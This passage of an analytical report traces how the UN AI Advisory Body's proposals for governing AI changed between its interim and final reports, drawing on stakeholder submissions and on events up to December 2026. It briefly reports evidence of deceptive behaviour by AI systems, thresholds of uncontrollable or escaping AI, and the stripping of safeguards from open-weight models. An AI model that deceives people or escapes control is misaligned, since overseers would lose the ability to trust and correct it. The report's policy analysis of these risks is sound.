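AlgorithmWatch made the sharpest criticism of the interim report's tone, accusing the Advisory Body's members of constructing a "false balance" between risks and opportunities. It argued that many of the promised benefits were speculative, while AI already helped advertisers target people and employers track workers. It also rejected weighing risks against opportunities, because efficiency gains cannot make up for violations of people's rights. The report presented early warning systems for disasters as a way AI could help with climate change. AlgorithmWatch found this cynical, since better disaster relief does not stop the climate from changing and AI uses large amounts of energy, water and minerals.

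Derechos Digitales likewise objected to "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology can solve social and political problems by itself. It argued that the Sustainable Development Goals depend on political will rather than AI, and asked the members to remove a box of examples of beneficial uses. APC shared this concern but applauded the report's overall balance between positive and negative effects. Bryson called the box on climate, which AlgorithmWatch's example came from, "superb".

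In August 2024, the technology envoy's office ran a second survey, on opportunities, which asked only about AI's positive effects. Even so, some of the answers support the sceptics. The UN AI Advisory Body reported that about 120 experts from 38 countries responded. Only 21% of those who answered for poorer countries thought AI likely to have a major positive effect on the development goals there within three years, compared with 46% for richer countries. About two thirds expected AI to do nothing to reduce inequality.

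The members conceded in the final report that some claims about AI in science "might be hyped" and that domain experts should test claims of benefit. They also listed "technosolutionism" among the risks. But they still organised the subject around opportunities and risks and kept the idea of "missed uses". They did not answer AlgorithmWatch's argument that some harms cannot be traded for benefits.

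The Advisory Body's members made a clearer change on the environment. Kaye had complained that the interim report gave little attention to AI's demand for energy or the mining of rare minerals. The earlier list of risks had combined natural resources with finance and infrastructure. The final report made the environment a separate risk category, which covers excessive use of energy, water and materials. The members also noted that there were few agreed standards on AI's energy consumption, but they proposed no limit on it.

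### Existential risk, openness and AI welfare

AlgorithmWatch objected to what it called the interim report's "existential threat" rhetoric, arguing that such language distracts from current harms and could even excuse them for the sake of a supposed greater good in the future. By contrast, Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, signed by 17 researchers at Oxford and New York University in a personal capacity, criticizes the report for mentioning existential risk so cautiously that readers might doubt whether to take it seriously. The signatories wanted the precautionary principle to become a guiding principle.

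They also suggested crisis exercises, for example one in which an openly available model turns out to help with biological weapons. Governments could agree in advance how to respond if AI passed certain thresholds of capability or computing power. APC's submission also called for precaution and a halt to risky development beyond a defined threshold, but it approached the subject from human rights and gender justice, so support for precaution need not depend on a particular view about extinction.

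The UN AI Advisory Body moved in the other direction on this point. The interim report had invoked the precautionary principle in its main text, but the final report mentions it only in a footnote listing principles from environmental law. The members wrote that they had met people who feared extinction and others who expected boundless benefits, and that they did not know what would happen. They chose to concentrate on near-term risks, but acknowledged that with technology this fast and opaque, waiting for a threat to emerge could make any response too late, which is close to the precautionary argument.

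The Global Priorities Institute signatories also worried about open models. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot take them back. Other people can then remove the model's safeguards or train it to do something dangerous. The signatories preferred selective openness, such as free access to a safe service without access to the weights, and asked the members to stop listing the sharing of open models as an institutional function. APC wanted the members to promote open source AI more strongly as a basis for inclusive collaboration.

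The members answered with a two-page box on "meaningful openness", a middle position between publishing everything and nothing, and asked a future scientific panel to work out the details. The box covers innovation, transparency and companies that exaggerate how open their models are, but not the irreversible release of model weights. It also oddly states that most open-source models are available through programming interfaces that do not share the original code, which better describes closed models.

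The submission's most unusual request was to change the first guiding principle to "inclusively and for the benefit of all", without the word "by", so that it would cover beings that cannot take part in governance, including infants, animals and possibly AI systems. The signatories argued that future AI systems might be conscious or sentient and so have moral standing, meaning that their interests would count for their own sake. The Advisory Body did not respond to the request and left the wording unchanged. It also did not hold a deep dive on AI welfare or existential risk, which the signatories had requested too.

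Bryson's main objection was that the Advisory Body's members wrote about AI as though it were a single actor, rather than a set of software techniques and digital services that companies build and sell. A sentence about "the full impacts of AI" made no sense to her, because the impacts depend on the product and its use. She argued that this language also hides who is responsible, which should normally be whoever sold the product. She would have asked how digital technology changes what governments can do, and therefore what they owe their residents. In the final report, the members described AI as a "suite of technologies" and an "amorphous term", but they did not reorganize the report around her question.

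### Too much governance or too little?

Industry groups mainly worried that the UN would do too much. WITSA, an international alliance of technology associations, and the US-based Consumer Technology Association argued in joint comments that regulating AI development was "well beyond the UN's international role". They opposed any new supervisory body that would overlap with national regulators, and any rule that would force companies to publish models or reveal trade secrets. They wanted the UN to study existing standards before writing more. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) was milder, asking for flexible approaches that support innovation.

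AlgorithmWatch called the report's seven proposed functions "shockingly under-ambitious". By its count, six involved only observation, voluntary rules or self-regulation. It accepted that a binding global treaty was not feasible at the time, but wanted the Advisory Body to analyse existing binding laws and show how other regions could adapt them. APC supported a specialised UN body in principle but feared more bureaucracy. It thought existing bodies often failed because governments gave them too little money and political support, and that another institution would not solve this problem.

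In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body came closer to industry's position on institutions. The members proposed a small office rather than a regulator, and a UN forum to compare standards rather than write new ones. They relied on voluntary contributions for access to computing power and models. Industry did not necessarily persuade them, since governments were also reluctant to pay for a large organisation. Companies also did not get everything they wanted, since the members called some disclosure of training data "essential" and saw a need for binding norms for developers. The members partly met AlgorithmWatch's request by suggesting that the UN could collect AI laws and policies from around the world, but they did not include the analysis it had asked for.

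### The UN's summary of the feedback

Box 7 of the advisory body's final report summarises reactions to the five principles. It reports that the fifth principle, on the UN Charter and human rights, received the strongest support from governments, companies, academics and civil society. Many people asked for detailed plans, and a common concern was how to hold someone responsible for harmful AI and deal with market power. Governments wanted clearer ways to define the public interest, and several groups asked for more on data.

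Much of this matches the published submissions. Kaye, Derechos Digitales and AlgorithmWatch wanted more on human rights, and many submissions called for action on concentrated power. Kaye and Derechos Digitales also criticised the third principle for combining data protection with data sharing without explaining how to reconcile them.

The UN AI Advisory Body left the most awkward criticism out of Box 7, which does not mention the accusation of hype, the case against interoperability or the dispute over existential risk. It also softens industry's views. According to the members, companies emphasised responsible use and "breaking down barriers to access", but WITSA and its partner had opposed compulsory access and questioned the UN's authority to regulate. The members also wrote that academics praised the principles as universal, although Bryson had asked them to delete the word "universal"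 from the fourth principle.

The members used words such as "many" and "some" without giving counts, so readers cannot tell how common each view was. They also named no government, so a view attributed to "governmental entities" could have come from two countries or fifty. A box about principles could not cover every comment, and a few published submissions may not be typical of the more than 250.

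## What changed in the final report, and what became of the proposals?

The UN AI Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024. The wording of the five guiding principles barely changed, but the members replaced the seven institutional functions with seven recommendations for specific bodies and arrangements. Most of these would help governments share knowledge and resources. The members postponed monitoring, verification and enforcement, and did not propose an international AI agency.

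### From functions to recommendations

Of the final report's proposals, the scientific panel follows most directly from a function in the interim report. It would have 30 to 50 experts serving in a personal capacity, as the Advisory Body's members did, and would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks. It would also produce quarterly digests on how AI could help with the SDGs, and special reports on new risks. The interim report had suggested an assessment every six months, so the main report became less frequent, although 74% of the experts surveyed in May 2024 expected technical change to speed up.

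Governments would discuss the panel's reports at a policy dialogue, which would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. An AI standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and technical standards and look for gaps. The main international standards organisations had adopted 117 AI standards by June 2024, up from three in 2018, but had not agreed on the meaning of basic terms such as "fairness" and "safety".

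A capacity development network would link training centres around the world and give researchers and officials access to expertise, data and computing power. A global fund would help pay for this. The members estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind, which was less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. They had in mind small and medium-sized models, such as ones for training farmers in their own languages, and said they could not guarantee computing power that even the richest countries struggle to get. The members evidently did not want to build a rival to the leading companies, a question the interim report had left open.

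It is less clear who would pay. The members reported that companies had given the UN's existing Joint SDG Fund only $83,155 since 2017, and nothing in 2023. They did not explain why companies would give more to a fund for AI.

The last two recommendations were a global framework for AI training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The office would report to the Secretary-General, support the other bodies and help the many UN organisations working on AI to "speak with one voice". The content of the old functions and the new recommendations suggests the following pairs, though the members did not publish a table matching them.

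| Function in the interim report | Nearest successor | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess where AI is heading | Scientific panel | Main assessment yearly instead of every six months |
| 2. Make different countries' rules work together | Policy dialogue | No Global AI Governance Framework |
| 3. Harmonise standards, safety and risk frameworks | Standards exchange | Compares standards but does not set them |
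| 4. Facilitate the development and use of AI | Capacity network, data framework | No proposal on liability |
| 5. Share data, compute and talent | Capacity network, global fund, data framework | Cost estimate added |
| 6. Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response | Scientific panel, policy dialogue | Governments share incidents voluntarily; emergency response postponed |
| 7. Secure compliance and accountability | None | Postponed |

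### What the members added

The data framework came out of the consultation. People who responded to the interim report pointed out that the third guiding principle, on data governance, needed further functions to put it into practice. They also thought the members had said too little about how companies collect training data and keep it secret. Both practices can threaten people's rights and strengthen the largest firms.

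In reply, the members proposed that a body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law start work on common definitions, standards for recording where training data comes from, and model contracts for sharing it. They also explained how a data trust can protect data while it is being used, which the interim report had not done. People or organisations pool their data, and trustees control access on terms the owners set. For example, patients could let researchers train a model on their records to study one disease, while keeping their legal rights over the records.

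The outcome would not have to be binding law. This makes agreement easier, but a company that already has exclusive access to valuable data has little reason to join. The members called the market for AI data "something of a 'wild west'", and model contracts alone may do little to change it.

The final report's most quoted statistic is that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the Council of Europe's drafting group for its AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 statement, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one in Eastern Europe and none in the Western group.

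The members also reported that just seven countries were party to all seven initiatives. This is less revealing, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, which limited the possible number to seven. The larger figure also depends on the choice of sample, which leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, and does not count countries that took part only through the European Union or the African Union. It is still good evidence that most poorer countries had no part in the smaller groups where richer governments were working out their approach to AI. Readers can also check this count, unlike the Advisory Body's earlier, unpublished comparison.

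The members also reduced the six categories of risk to four: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. Groups, values and norms now come under politics and society, while financial stability and critical infrastructure come under the economy. Oddly, they list AI's interaction with chemical, biological and nuclear systems as a risk to individuals, although it could harm millions of people at once. The list still has no entry for humans losing control of AI, even though the members wrote elsewhere that the prospect of uncontrollable AI might one day justify an international agency.

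### Why the members did not propose an agency

The members' terms of reference had allowed them to recommend an agency, but they decided against it, citing mainly what they had heard in the consultation. People had told them that governments would need to agree on treaty obligations before anyone could set up institutions to monitor and enforce them. The case for an agency with such powers "has not been made thus far", they wrote, and governments had shown little appetite for an expensive new organisation. However, the members also recorded requests, apparently from international and civil society organisations, for a new entity with "muscle and teeth".

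The argument about treaties is strong for inspections, because UN inspectors could not enter a data centre in California or Shenzhen without the consent of the American or Chinese government, and a treaty is the usual way to get it. The argument is weaker for monitoring and reporting. The members themselves noted that the Financial Stability Board and the Financial Action Task Force manage financial risks without treaties. The task force's members review each other's rules on money laundering, and countries that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations.

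If a treaty does have to come first, that is also a reason to start negotiating early. The members' history of chemical weapons treaties runs from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. They urged governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, which 120 states supported, but did not propose negotiations on the dangers of advanced AI in general. In November 2026, Guterres was still asking governments to launch negotiations on the weapons treaty, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

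It is a little strange that the experts said nobody had made the case for an agency, since the UN had asked them to consider exactly that. The final report makes a better argument elsewhere, by comparing AI with nuclear energy. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and states control much of the material. Weapons that use AI may be cheap and easy to hide, and private companies have many of the most powerful systems. An agency modelled on the IAEA might therefore not know what to inspect.

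The members were sensible to consider the lack of political support for an agency, even though it doesn't show whether the world needs one. They wanted proposals that governments could carry out within a year, and a proposal for a large agency might have achieved nothing. Governments later created two of the bodies the members recommended.

The modest approach is difficult to reconcile with the members' own warning, in paragraph 206, against waiting for a threat to emerge. They argued that regular scientific assessments and policy dialogue "would ensure that the world is not surprised". But governments can see a danger coming and still be unable to do anything about it. The interim report had estimated that it would take more than three years to set up emergency response, verification and enforcement. If that was right, the panel would have to warn governments more than three years ahead,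 and earlier still if they had to negotiate a treaty first. The modest approach would therefore work only if AI's dangers developed slowly, which the members did not assume. They could have recommended less demanding preparations, such as drafting possible treaty terms or agreeing on whom governments should contact in an emergency.

### What happened to incident reporting

Postponing these functions had its clearest effect on the proposals for incidents and emergencies. The members had called for a global response capacity in the interim report, but in the final report they instead recommended that governments use the policy dialogue to "share voluntarily significant AI incidents that stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies".

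If a flaw in a widely used AI model shut down hospital systems in several countries, the affected governments could, under the final report's proposals, describe what had happened at the next dialogue, perhaps months later, but they would not have to. The company that made the model would have no duty to tell anyone. The scientific panel could publish a special report afterwards, but no international body would be responsible for coordinating help while the hospitals were offline.

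The wording also leaves out near misses. If the company fixed the flaw before any state agency was overwhelmed, the incident would not qualify, although other developers could learn a lot from it. The members suggested that a policy workshop might discuss thresholds for reporting incidents. They wanted something faster only for disinformation, where they called for governments and companies to share information in real time to take down deceptive content before it spread, but they did not make this a recommendation.

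### When the members would reconsider

The members named three possible thresholds for reconsidering an agency: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which they said AI systems in 2024 did not show. An agency could then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states were meeting their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. This would restore most of what the members had removed from the sixth and seventh functions.

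These thresholds are too vague to settle an argument. Someone who expects uncontrollable AI within ten years could say that the "prospect" already exists, while a sceptic could wait until a system escapes. Traceability is easier to test, because investigators can try to find out who is running a system. But the world would cross that threshold only after somebody had deployed an untraceable system, and the members warned against that kind of waiting. They suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question, and left any decision to begin a formal process to member states. They did not say who would announce that the world had crossed a threshold.

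### What exists in December 2026

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out. In it, they committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and starting a global dialogue on AI governance. They also asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary options for financing AI capacity in developing countries. The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in 2025 through resolution 79/325. The panel has a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate", according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. It has 40 members serving in a personal capacity, much as the Advisory Body had proposed.

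The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The United Nations (2026) summarised the panel's main difficulty in terms close to paragraph 206: policymakers need evidence, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". His warnings are at least a reason to ask whether the world is approaching the Advisory Body's threshold of uncontrollable AI, but a strictly scientific panel is poorly placed to propose an agency.

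The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported that governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discussed risks, unequal access to AI and human oversight. The second will be in New York in May 2027, according to UN text reproduced in beSpacific's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*. Governments that rely on the dialogue to share incidents will therefore wait ten months between the first two meetings, rather than the roughly six the Advisory Body had in mind.

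Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), reprinted from the UN's news service. This can't be literally true, because the General Assembly had unanimously adopted a resolution on AI in March 2024. He may have meant dedicated talks on how to govern AI, in which case the dialogue probably reached many of the 118 countries the Advisory Body had counted. It is harder to tell whether they had any influence there.

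The fund and the office have made less progress. In November 2026, the news service wrote only that Guterres "has proposed" a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. The nearest equivalent to the AI office is the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which covers more than AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the former technology envoy, leads it.

Guterres has moved towards the functions that the Advisory Body postponed. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said in September 2026 that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated and nobody could verify them. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight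 of advanced models. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This would fill one of the gaps in the Advisory Body's proposal. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to verify risks.

At the same summit, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's AI models in an emergency. She said yes, and wanted the switch to be a condition of buying the models. The interim report had left open who would control such switches. Under Mottley's proposal, each country would have its own, though a small country would still need enough bargaining power to get that condition into the contract.

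Guterres has asked governments to begin discussions, so the framework does not yet bind anyone. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, eleven months before the deadline he set.
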